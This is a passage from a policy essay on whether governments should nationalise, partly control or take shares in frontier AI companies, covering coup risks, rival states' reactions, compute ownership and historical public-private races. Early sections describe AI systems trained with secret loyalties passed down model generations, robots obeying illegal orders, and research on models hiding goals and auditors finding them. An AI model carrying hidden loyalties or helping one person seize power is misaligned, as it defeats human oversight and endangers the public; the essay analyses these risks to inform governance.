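The next step is to make the systems loyal to one person. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. If their developers trained them to follow both the law and the president without specifying which took priority, some robots might carry out an illegal order. A project leader could also secretly tell AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass that loyalty to the next until it reached systems that the armed forces bought.

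Government departments and armies would have ordinary reasons to replace people with AI, such as cutting costs or keeping up with a rival. Each replacement would remove someone who might have leaked a document or refused an order. Cheap AI labour would also let a leader enforce minor laws against political opponents whom the state previously lacked the staff to pursue.

The final seizure of power might not need a fully automated army. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small groups can succeed if other forces stay out of the way. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else's could disable the rest of the army, or AI might design and build weapons in secret. Strikes would achieve little afterwards if machines did most of the work, and the new ruler could replace even those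 who had helped.

This argument challenges Aschenbrenner's case for a government project. He trusts the existing chain of command partly because officers can refuse illegal orders, but that protection disappears if the officers' subordinates are machines that always obey. A president who no longer needs soldiers would pose the same danger he fears from a chief executive who no longer needs staff.

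Some of these steps are better supported than others. Researchers have trained AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but Davidson and colleagues describe the deception possible in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. They also cite an experiment in which teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Outside auditors might therefore be able to catch a disloyal system, but only if its owner lets them see how it was made.

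A single project would make such checks harder. Forethought argues that no competitor would have the expertise to expose malpractice, and that the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. The project would also work more closely with the government, because one president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Congress could require the project to let private companies adapt and sell its models, but a later government could reverse that policy, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive.

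Forethought says it is very unclear whether centralising AI development would be good or bad, but its best guess is that the harm from concentrated power outweighs the benefits. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided post on the dangers of a single project, concedes that having many developers may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

Companies can concentrate power too. Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties in AI systems. In one of their scenarios, a chief executive orders robots to build an army of tiny drones when the government tries to break up his company. Frontier development was already concentrated in a few companies by April 2025, when only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Rising costs may reduce the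 number of developers further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest models, about ten minds would get to decide almost everything.

Private ownership would offer even less protection if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI could then determine what happened next for the whole world, including whether it gave power back to others.

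The political argument is therefore for several independent projects that can check one another, which leaving companies alone would not guarantee. Davidson and colleagues want governments to require audits and strong security, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. They would accept a single project only if it were necessary to reduce other risks. They also want contracts that limit how governments use AI, much as Anthropic has tried to limit military use of its models. Thierer would probably dislike some of these rules, but both arguments support companies being able to refuse the state.

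### How rivals might see a national project

China might object less to an American company building very powerful AI than to the US government doing it. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, compares private companies, a US national project, and a project in which the United States works with democratic allies and private firms. He ranks them on seven properties.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
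|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: tests systems thoroughly before use | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: avoids harmful races | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by its owner | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The national project ranks last on the three properties that matter most to people who fear war or tyranny. But private companies rank last on legitimacy, security and safety, so the comparison does not favour leaving AI to them overall. Belfield prefers the allied project, though he has doubts about its feasibility. His rankings are judgements and do not show how large the differences are. A slightly higher risk of war, for instance, could matter more than a large gain in legitimacy.

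On war, he reasons that a country that expects to lose the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten action such as cyberattacks, blockades or military strikes. A national project would look more threatening to that country because one leader could secretly decide to use advanced AI in a surprise attack. The wartime Manhattan Project was so secret that Congress and the vice president did not know how the government was funding it. It would be harder to bring allies and companies into a plan for a surprise attack. An allied project would also have to share information among its members, and it could show some of that information to rivals to reassure them.

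Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang go further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to disable any rival project that threatens to give its owner overwhelming power, and they call extreme escalation the typical outcome of a US Manhattan Project for superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that rivals might first try to keep up by stealing the research, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, and might turn to military force if that failed. By preventing theft, better security could make an attack more likely, which counts against Aschenbrenner's security argument.

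The strongest objection is that rivals may already treat American AI companies as arms of the state. Beijing has good reason to do so if, as reported, the National Security Agency has used Anthropic's Mythos model against Chinese networks. Kokotajlo says security experts at major labs suspect that China has already penetrated those labs. Barnett and Scher think states can probably see and sabotage one another's AI work currently, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. A bomb or a cyberattack could disable a private data centre as easily as a public one.

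Still, a rival might react more strongly to an official project. Forethought expects that an American merger would lead China to speed up its own work and try harder to steal the model weights. That would reduce the lead the United States gained by combining its chips. The effect depends on whether Beijing would judge American intentions differently, which outsiders cannot easily measure.

### Evidence that would separate the views

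No Western government has merged its frontier labs, so the evidence is indirect. To test the economic argument, researchers could compare companies in which the US government has taken stakes with similar companies without them. Less research or fewer new products after the government bought in would support Thierer, provided that the companies were not already in trouble. Sacks's version depends more on the gap between the leading companies. If one moved far ahead and cheap open models stopped keeping up, private ownership would no longer provide the competition he values.

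The most useful test of the political argument would be whether independent auditors could reliably find loyalties deliberately hidden in a model. If they could, a single government project would be less dangerous, provided it had to give the auditors access. Forethought says it would also change its mind if somebody designed checks that such a project could not ignore once it became powerful, but it has not seen a convincing design.

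People's views also depend on how they weigh the risk of a coup against the risk of a disaster that no human intended. Hadshar and Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis of a single project, put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher might accept more concentrated power if a single project were more willing to stop development.

The international argument depends on China's response and its supply of chips. Forethought acknowledges that centralising could increase the American lead if China lacked the computing power to speed up. Evidence that Beijing was merging its own labs or stepping up theft after each American move towards state control would support the case against a national project. If attempts at theft stayed much the same whoever ran the labs, that case would be weaker, and the choice would depend more on whether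 companies could defend themselves as well as a government could.

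## The case for partial control through access, conditions and public shares

Supporters of partial control think a government can meet most of its needs by demanding better security, testing models before release or claiming priority use of computing power, while investors keep ownership of the company. Some would also give the public a share of the profits, though this serves a different purpose and has its own problems.

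### Control without ownership

AI governance researchers put forward "soft nationalisation" in 2024 as an alternative to Aschenbrenner's forecast of a single government project. They reasoned that a state concerned with national security wants to use the best models for hacking and weapons development and to keep them from rivals, but may care little about who sells a chatbot to a bank. Contracts, security rules and limits on customers can give it most of what it wants, while ownership would add little and cause a great deal of legal and political trouble. On this view, officials will add new controls as AI becomes more capable, and will take ownership only if the other controls fail.

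A government can apply each form of control lightly or strictly. With staff, for example, it might first limit what researchers can disclose, then bar them from working for rival countries, and in an extreme case require them to work for the state.

A full takeover would also be difficult in practice, because Google and Microsoft have built AI into their other products, and a government could not easily remove their laboratories without damaging the rest of their businesses. In one of the forecast's scenarios, set in 2035, a biotech start-up's AI makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses. The US government takes over that company and bans similar private research, but leaves the wider AI industry in private hands.

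One objection is that these obstacles would matter little in an emergency. If a president and Congress believed that superintelligence would soon determine which country dominated the world, they would probably find the money and the legal authority. Defenders of the forecast reply that politicians will take perhaps three to five years to become that alarmed, and will try milder measures in the meantime. Events up to late 2026 fit this view, since Washington has gained early access to models and restricted a release without taking over a frontier lab. But if AI improves fast enough, politicians may not have three to five years.

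### Stages and triggers

The Cairo Review arranges government controls into stages. In the first, the government receives reports on models, safety incidents and large computing clusters. In the second, conditional permission, officials have a say over some training runs and releases, and over who may use the riskiest capabilities. The third, operational integration, involves classified development, secure sites for selected models, and government priority for chips and electricity. A laboratory at this stage would resemble a defence contractor, privately owned but dependent on the state.

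Four kinds of event could push Washington into the third stage or beyond it:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold, for instance by making biological weapons much easier to build. The alarm would be greater if its own developer called it unsafe for general release.
- Officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in ability, or find that they cannot evaluate it independently.
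- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models for work such as targeting or cyber operations, and demand guaranteed access and the right to override the company.
- A shock comes from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough or proof that a rival has connected frontier models to its military systems.

The Cairo Review treats Mythos as an early case of the first trigger. Anthropic withheld the model from the general public and gave it to selected organisations. In the Review's opinion, Anthropic thereby conceded the main premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

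The triggers are so broad that almost any serious crisis would match one, so they are hard to prove wrong. The stages also work better as a list of measures than as a timetable. According to the Review, Anthropic already has engineers working inside the National Security Agency, a third-stage measure, while federal testing of new models remains voluntary.

Because most labs rely on a few cloud companies, a government may also be able to influence a release through the owner of the data centre. Amazon's cloud business, for example, reportedly warned US officials about the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the June restriction. The Review also warns that foreign customers who fear that Washington could cut off an American model have more reason to choose a Chinese one that they can download and keep.

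### A legal power to block releases

The 2024 forecast predicted soft nationalisation but recommended none of its levers. The Cairo Review calls for more oversight, partly to keep either Washington or Beijing from deciding that seizure is the only safe course. Anthropic has gone further and asked for a law that would let the government stop its products.

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should regulate frontier models somewhat as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and wants checks on both.

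The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) would apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. An independent evaluator with access to each company's most capable models would publish a review of its findings.

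A government agency could act if a company skipped these steps or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases until the company fixed the problem, and in extreme cases limits on a model already in use. This is milder than the comparison with aviation suggests, because an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, while the agency Anthropic proposes would step in only after finding a violation.

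Anthropic proposes several limits on the agency. Congress could require it to go to court to impose any penalty, bar it from acting on its own estimate of the risk, and make it treat equally capable models alike. Companies would have a fast way to appeal. In an emergency, the agency might impose a temporary measure that would lapse unless a court upheld it.

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied, but said the government should block releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard. If all of Anthropic's proposed restraints had been law, verbal evidence of one narrow weakness would probably not have been enough to justify the order. The same restraints could also prevent officials from acting on secret intelligence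 about a danger that the evaluators had missed. Anthropic presents the restraints as options to combine, so Congress would have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, is weaker on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release.

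Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds weaken that charge because they exempt small companies. Still, a competitor that grew past them would have to pay for work that Anthropic already does.

### Proposals for public shares

Most proposals for public shares are mainly about money, but Senator Sanders' plan also seeks control. Under his Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, each company would issue new shares until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, halving every existing owner's stake. Whenever the company later issued shares, including to employees, it would have to issue the same number to the government.

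The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics, so it extends well beyond the frontier labs. A company with other large businesses would have to separate its AI business first. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The law would protect these directors if they put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit.

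Sanders' office calculates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. Unless the fund sold shares, most of the cash would have to come from dividends, which laboratories that lose billions of dollars a year are unlikely to pay soon. The bill is still a proposal and has made little visible progress. It did not yet have a number when Sanders released the text on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

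President Trump liked part of the idea. On 5 June he told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Reuters columnist Mike Dolan quotes him as saying that he and Sanders were not far apart on economics. But the administration's talks were about companies giving up shares voluntarily, which is very different from a 50% tax.

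Altman first suggested a government stake in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* (2026). Under the proposal reported by July 2026, OpenAI and other leading AI companies would each put 5% of their shares into a public fund. The fund would be modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a dividend, $1,000 each in 2025. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, valued OpenAI's contribution at about $42.6 billion and cited a Financial Times report that the plan might need an act of Congress. It was unclear whether the other companies supported the proposal.

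The same 5% would now be worth about $62.5 billion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that investors accepted the higher valuation in November, after OpenAI postponed its stock market listing. Neither OpenAI nor the White House has announced an agreement.

Anthropic instead promised in October to give 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) says the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. The fund would sit inside Anthropic, and the state would own none of the shares. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) found that the company had not yet decided who would benefit.

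Intel is the most often cited precedent. In August 2025 Trump called for the resignation of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Days later, by Trump's account, he suggested that Intel give the government a 10% stake, and Tan agreed. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* (2026) reports that the government bought 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. The stake's value peaked at $61 billion but had fallen to roughly $41 billion by late October 2026.

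The Intel deal shows that a president can obtain a large stake through negotiation and pressure, without a new law. It is a weaker guide to OpenAI, because the government put money into Intel, whereas OpenAI would be giving its shares away. A profit on a chipmaker's shares is also weak evidence of whether owning part of a laboratory would give the state any control over its models. Trump may extend the approach to Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use. He said on 23 November that he would have loved a stake but worried about the legal issues, and CBS News cites a report from about a week later that he was considering one.

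### Why shares do not give access to models

A share entitles its owner to part of any dividend and to whatever a buyer will pay for it. A voting share also gives its owner a say in choosing directors and in some major decisions. Neither voting nor non-voting shares let their owners use the company's property, so a shareholder in OpenAI cannot demand its model weights.

If OpenAI someday paid $10 billion in dividends, a government with a non-voting 5% stake would receive $500 million, but it would still need a contract, a voluntary agreement or a law to test the next model before release. The National Security Agency has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos without the government owning any of the company, so access does not depend on shares.

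Voting shares offer more influence. With half the votes, Sanders' commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, though it could not pass one alone. Its directors would probably see confidential plans, but they would need support from the rest of the board to give the model weights to an intelligence agency.

### Informal control and the law

Partial control often depends on a company's reluctance to risk the consequences of refusing. The Cairo Review relays reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their models, although such access is voluntary under the executive order. September's White House accord on model audits was only "morally binding", according to The National. A company that gives in to such an expectation has no order to challenge in court, and the public may never learn what the government asked for.

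Formal orders can be almost as unclear. After the Fable 5 restriction, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States had the power and the will to stop a model, but no clear answer on who should decide or what evidence should be enough. In the Cairo Review's view, cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the process.

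One advantage of informality is speed. Negotiators ended the Fable 5 restriction after 18 days, and a court case might have taken longer. But speed does little to help a company with poor connections in Washington.

A law like the one Anthropic wants would answer much of this objection. Congress would first have to pass it, and Axios judged in June that the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act. Even with the law in place, officials could still put pressure on a company through defence contracts, export licences or permits for data centres, so the law would need to limit those methods too.

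### The state as shareholder and regulator

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee, and that owning shares gives the referee a stake in the teams. At the November valuation, a government that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose about $6 billion on paper if a safety rule lowered the company's value by 10%.

The government already taxes companies' profits, so it has some interest in their success without owning shares. A stake ties that interest to particular companies. Taking equal stakes in all the leading labs would give officials less reason to favour one over another, but still a reason to protect the group from new competitors and expensive rules.

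Owning shares could also draw the government into rescuing a failing AI company. The Decoder compares this danger to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments bailed out firms they considered too big to fail. Sanders' bill forbids using its fund for such a rescue, though a later Congress could find the money elsewhere.

S. Yash Kalash, writing for Tech Policy Press, would keep any government stake passive. A separate public fund would hold the shares, and its votes would be capped or suspended. The companies would get no exemption from competition law, liability or safety rules. These limits would reduce the conflict of interest by removing most of the state's influence as an owner. Sanders wants that influence, and his bill tries to make it independent of the White House. Congressional leaders would supply the lists of candidates for the commission, no party could hold more than four of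 the seven seats, and the president could remove members only for misconduct or failure to do the job.

The two designs are hard to combine. A passive stake is relatively safe but gives the government little beyond money, which it could also raise through taxes. An active stake gives it power over the company, and whoever controls Congress and the presidency will want a say in how the commission uses it.

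The existing American holdings lack even Kalash's protections. DeHaven says the administration built the portfolio without congressional approval, and Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that it has many dealmakers but no chief investment officer. A stake in Nvidia would add a personal conflict of interest for Trump, who owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of its shares, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments. DeHaven expects the Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, to investigate the government's stakes in 2027.

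## Whether private firms have overtaken the state, and whether the two race

All three positions on state control assume something about whether private companies or governments are ahead. Public data on money, chips and models all suggest that the companies lead, but none covers everything a government might be doing in secret.

### Who pays for research

The federal government once paid for most American research and development (R&D). The shares in this table come from spending totals in the National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026), and the 2024 figures are estimates.

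| Year | Federal share of US R&D funding | Business share |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 67% | 31% |
| 1980 | 47% | 49% |
| 2000 | 25% | 69% |
| 2024 | 19% | 75% |

Business first outspent the federal government on R&D in 1980. The federal share fell mostly because companies spent much more, but federal R&D spending also shrank relative to the economy. It peaked at 1.86% of GDP in 1964 and fell to 0.63% in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). Business R&D spending stayed below 1% of GDP through the 1960s and reached 2.54% in 2024.

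The change is larger for military research. War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026) reports that defence fell from about 85% of federal R&D in the years around Sputnik to roughly 49% now. Defence's share of all American R&D therefore fell from about half in 1957 to about 9% in 2023. The article attributes the smaller share of federal R&D more to growth in civilian research, mainly in medicine, than to the Pentagon funding less research.

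The US federal government is still the largest funder of basic research, which aims at knowledge rather than a particular product. It paid for 40% of basic research in 2024, down from 58% in 2000, while the business share rose from 19% to 34%. Companies spend most heavily on development, so they are strongest at the stage closest to a finished AI model, and 42% of their R&D spending in 2023 went to software. But spending is only a rough guide to who has the better technology, because a well-funded agency can stay ahead in its own speciality, as the National Security Agency long did in secret cryptography.

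### Who owns the chips and trains the models

Computing power is a more direct measure for AI, because frontier training needs so many chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, uses data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025. The share owned by the public sector, which here includes universities, fell below 20%.

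The gap was also widening. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold. At those rates, if a company system and a public system start level, the company system will be about four times as powerful as the public one after four years.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power. Pilz and colleagues think its distribution is broadly representative, but it would miss any machine that a government had hidden. Sales records offer a partial check, because chipmakers report their revenue even when buyers want to keep their purchases private. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* uses these records to estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

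Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the US national laboratories among "other" owners, most of which are probably smaller cloud companies. Government-backed "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but even these seem to belong mostly to companies.

The company that owns a chip isn't always the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and American spy agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud. The state therefore uses some of the chips counted as private.

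Companies also train nearly all the best-known models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%) to industry. Universities produced one alone and five with companies, and other organisations produced the remaining two. The index has no separate category for governments. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, using criteria such as advancing the state of the art or attracting many citations, so a classified model could not appear on the list until somebody disclosed it.

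The list also omits models that companies keep for themselves. The America First Policy Institute argues that the best AI capabilities are in undisclosed models that only company staff can use, and that this leaves a loophole in the government's testing programme. If this is right, the public figures may understate the companies' lead over the state.

### How to test for a secret state model

Some people believe the US government has secret models that surpass anything the companies have. *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks what evidence could settle the matter. One commenter argues that no government could hide the computing power or find the staff, but gives no figures. A better answer would examine what a frontier model requires and how much of it a state could conceal.

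The most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and drew about 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that within two years the largest training run could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

In theory, there are enough unaccounted-for chips for a secret government project. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million went to China, and 3.36 million went to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. A government would still have to collect a large share of those chips without the manufacturers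 or their other customers noticing.

Electricity use is harder to hide at the largest scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A state could therefore power a cluster of that size off the grid. At that rate, 2.5 million H100s would need about 3,250 megawatts. Newer chips use less power for the same work, but even if they used a quarter as much, the site would need more than 800 megawatts.

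Such a site would also have to get rid of its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable at finding data centres above about 10 megawatts, largely because the cooling equipment is distinctive. Analysts might miss a site deliberately disguised or built underground. A data centre's purpose would be easier to hide than its existence, since satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a secret model or serving a bank.

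A secret project would also find it hard to recruit staff unnoticed. Few people have managed a frontier training run, and most of them work for a handful of companies, where colleagues would notice if they left together. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from most of Congress, but a modern equivalent would have to hire from an industry whose researchers talk to each other and to journalists.

The best evidence against a secret government model is that American spy agencies are trying to use the companies' models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story, reported in May that the agencies lacked the chips to use the newest of these models on their classified networks. The CIA and the National Security Agency could not test or use the latest versions of ChatGPT there. To fix this, the White House had approved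 a secret request for $9 billion, which Congress still had to grant, and was moving $800 million from elsewhere to get some capacity sooner.

If the cost of leading systems kept growing at the rate Pilz and colleagues measured, the largest system would have cost about $15 billion by then. The agencies were asking for less than that, mainly to run other people's models. The White House chief of staff had let the National Security Agency keep using an Anthropic model, although the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain threat. An agency with a better model of its own would have had little reason to seek that exception.

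The $9 billion request was secret, but it leaked before Congress had voted on it. A project large enough to beat the companies would probably be harder to hide, because it would cost much more and involve more people. One office might still conceivably have a model that the rest of the intelligence community knows nothing about, and officials could mislead reporters. The National Security Agency was still seeking access to companies' models in August, when *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described its role in the voluntary testing programme.

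A state is more likely to have a secret version of a company's model. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* described a plan to train a copy of a commercial model on military secrets, such as surveillance reports, in a secure data centre. The Pentagon would own the data. This training needs far less computing power than building a model from scratch, and it could put the state ahead in a narrow field, such as interpreting intercepted messages. But the state would still need the company for the next model.

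Several signs would suggest that a state was ahead of private firms. Agencies might stop asking for access to new commercial models. Many well-known researchers might disappear from the companies, or chip sales might exceed what known owners could have bought. An intelligence agency might do something that no available model could do, such as finding a class of software flaw years before anyone else. None of this would prove that a secret model existed, but several of these signs together would be hard to explain otherwise.

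The United States could probably afford to overtake its companies. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that pooling the country's AI computing power in one organisation would let training runs reach a given size about a year earlier. The annual cost would be a smaller share of GDP than NASA's budget was during the Apollo programme. But the big cloud companies own most of the country's AI chips, so the government could not pool them without the industry knowing.

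### Why a state and a company might race

The argument that states and companies race begins with a state that has a capability nobody else has. An agency that can break into a foreign network with a secret tool gains something every month until somebody else finds the weakness the tool exploits. If the gain is the same each month and stops once the weakness is found, a lead of 24 months is worth eight times as much as a lead of three.

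As private firms get closer to matching the agency's capabilities, the agency expects a shorter lead. It can respond by working faster, demanding private models earlier, or restricting who else gets them. Companies that expect restrictions have a reason to release their products before the rules take effect, and companies that fear losing their market to a government project have a reason to speed up their research. Their progress shortens the agency's expected lead again, which gives it more reason to hurry.

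First access to a private model likewise loses value once trusted partners get the model and start fixing the flaws it finds. The agency may therefore want longer than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, while the partners have an equally good reason to want a shorter wait.

This applies only to uses where one side's gain depends on the other side going without. It fits software flaws well but translation and logistics much less, because an army that translates captured documents faster is better off even if every company has the same tool. A government that wanted AI mainly for such work would welcome better private models, since competition would make them cheaper.

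In many economists' models of patent races, competitors try hardest when they are close together, and one that falls far behind tends to give up. Publicly available figures suggest that the US government is far behind the companies in training frontier models. By this reasoning, we would expect it to try to buy or borrow their work instead of racing to reproduce it, and agencies are largely doing that.

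### Celera and the Human Genome Project

A public project and a private company raced to sequence the human genome. The US government and Britain's Wellcome Trust largely funded the Human Genome Project, an international effort that began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera Genomics, that planned to sequence the genome in three years.

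The public project broke the genome into large pieces with known positions, then read each piece. Celera planned to shred the whole genome at once, read millions of short fragments and use computers to piece them together. This was faster, but many scientists doubted it would work on a genome with so many repeated passages.

The public side responded within days, when the Wellcome Trust increased its funding so that its centre near Cambridge could read a third of the genome instead of a sixth. In September 1998 the American leaders of the project moved the finishing date to 2003 and added a goal of a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft's deadline forward to the spring of 2000. President Clinton announced the two drafts together in June 2000, and the public project declared its sequence finished in April 2003.

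Celera's entry probably accounts for much of this acceleration, because the public project changed its dates so soon afterwards and decided to produce a draft before a finished sequence. Better sequencing machines would have allowed some of it anyway. Perkin-Elmer, Celera's parent company, supplied those machines to Celera and also sold them to the public laboratories.

The public scientists had agreed in Bermuda in 1996, two years before Celera existed, to put new stretches of sequence online within 24 hours. Competition with Celera made them hold to that rule more firmly and apply it to a large volume of rough sequence, which they had previously expected to refine much further before considering the work finished. Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its database, and talks on a joint effort in late 1999 failed largely over how long it could control the combined data.

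The open rule made the race lopsided, because Celera could download the public project's results every night while the public project could not see Celera's. Celera used public data in the genome it published in 2001. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera had not shown its method could work without that data, and Celera's scientists disagreed.

Drug companies had less reason to pay for Celera's database as the free version improved, and in 2005 Celera ended the subscriptions and released its data. The racing argument predicts this loss of value, except that here the private firm had the exclusive product and the public sector made the copies. The economist Heidi Williams has measured how Celera's temporary rights over some genes affected later research.

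### KMS Fusion and the national laboratories

A private firm can also beat the state and still end up depending on it. In laser fusion, powerful laser beams heat the outside of a tiny pellet of heavy hydrogen. As the surface blasts outwards, the rest of the pellet collapses inwards. If it gets hot and dense enough, some nuclei fuse and give off neutrons. The physics resembles that of a hydrogen bomb, so American weapons laboratories had studied it in secret since the 1960s.

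Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had advised the government, developed his own ideas for such pellets at the end of that decade. He took them to KMS Industries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which set up KMS Fusion and applied for patents. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the national laboratories, treated much of the work as secret. Under American atomic energy law, information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even outside government.

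The commission and the company also disagreed about ownership. Brueckner had seen classified research as a government adviser, so officials questioned how much of the invention was his. KMS said the ideas were new. The commission eventually let the company continue with its own money, under security rules the commission set.

On 1 May 1974 KMS Fusion detected neutrons after compressing a pellet with its laser, and it announced the result that month. Other groups had already produced neutrons by firing lasers at solid targets, but KMS got them from an imploding pellet before the national laboratories did. Some government scientists at first doubted that the neutrons came from the kind of fusion KMS described. The pellet also released only a minute fraction of the energy the laser had put in, so a fusion power station was still very far away.

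KMS could not pay for the next stage alone. Its founder, Keeve Siegel, collapsed while asking a congressional committee for support in March 1975 and died soon afterwards. The company then relied largely on government contracts, including work on making fuel pellets. The national laboratories built much larger lasers, and in December 2022 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory produced more fusion energy than its laser had delivered to the target.

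It is hard to say how much KMS sped up the government's work on laser fusion. Federal spending on it grew in the 1970s, but the oil crisis of 1973 and the technique's use in weapons research would have encouraged that anyway. The dispute is clearer evidence that a company racing a government that also regulates it cannot count on winning by being first. The agency that employed KMS's competitors also decided what KMS could publish and whether it owned its invention.

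### Public research that feeds private research

Public research usually supports private research, although the racing argument treats the two as rivals. Less than half of the R&D that the US government pays for takes place in its own laboratories. In 2023 it funded $142 billion of research (in 2017 dollars), of which universities carried out $44 billion and businesses $27 billion. Researchers and ideas from those projects then move into companies.

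Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen measured this effect in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), which the National Science Board lists among its studies on defence research. A simple comparison would be misleading because governments may fund industries that are already growing, or those in trouble. The economists therefore needed changes in public funding that were unrelated to an industry's commercial prospects.

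The economists used military spending, which rises and falls with wars, elections and threats from abroad. When a country increases its defence research, industries that usually get a large share of it, such as aerospace, gain more than those that usually get little. The economists predicted each industry's extra funding from the national change and the industry's usual share, then looked at how much of their own money companies spent afterwards. They did this for 26 industries in 26 OECD countries over 23 years, and separately for French firms.

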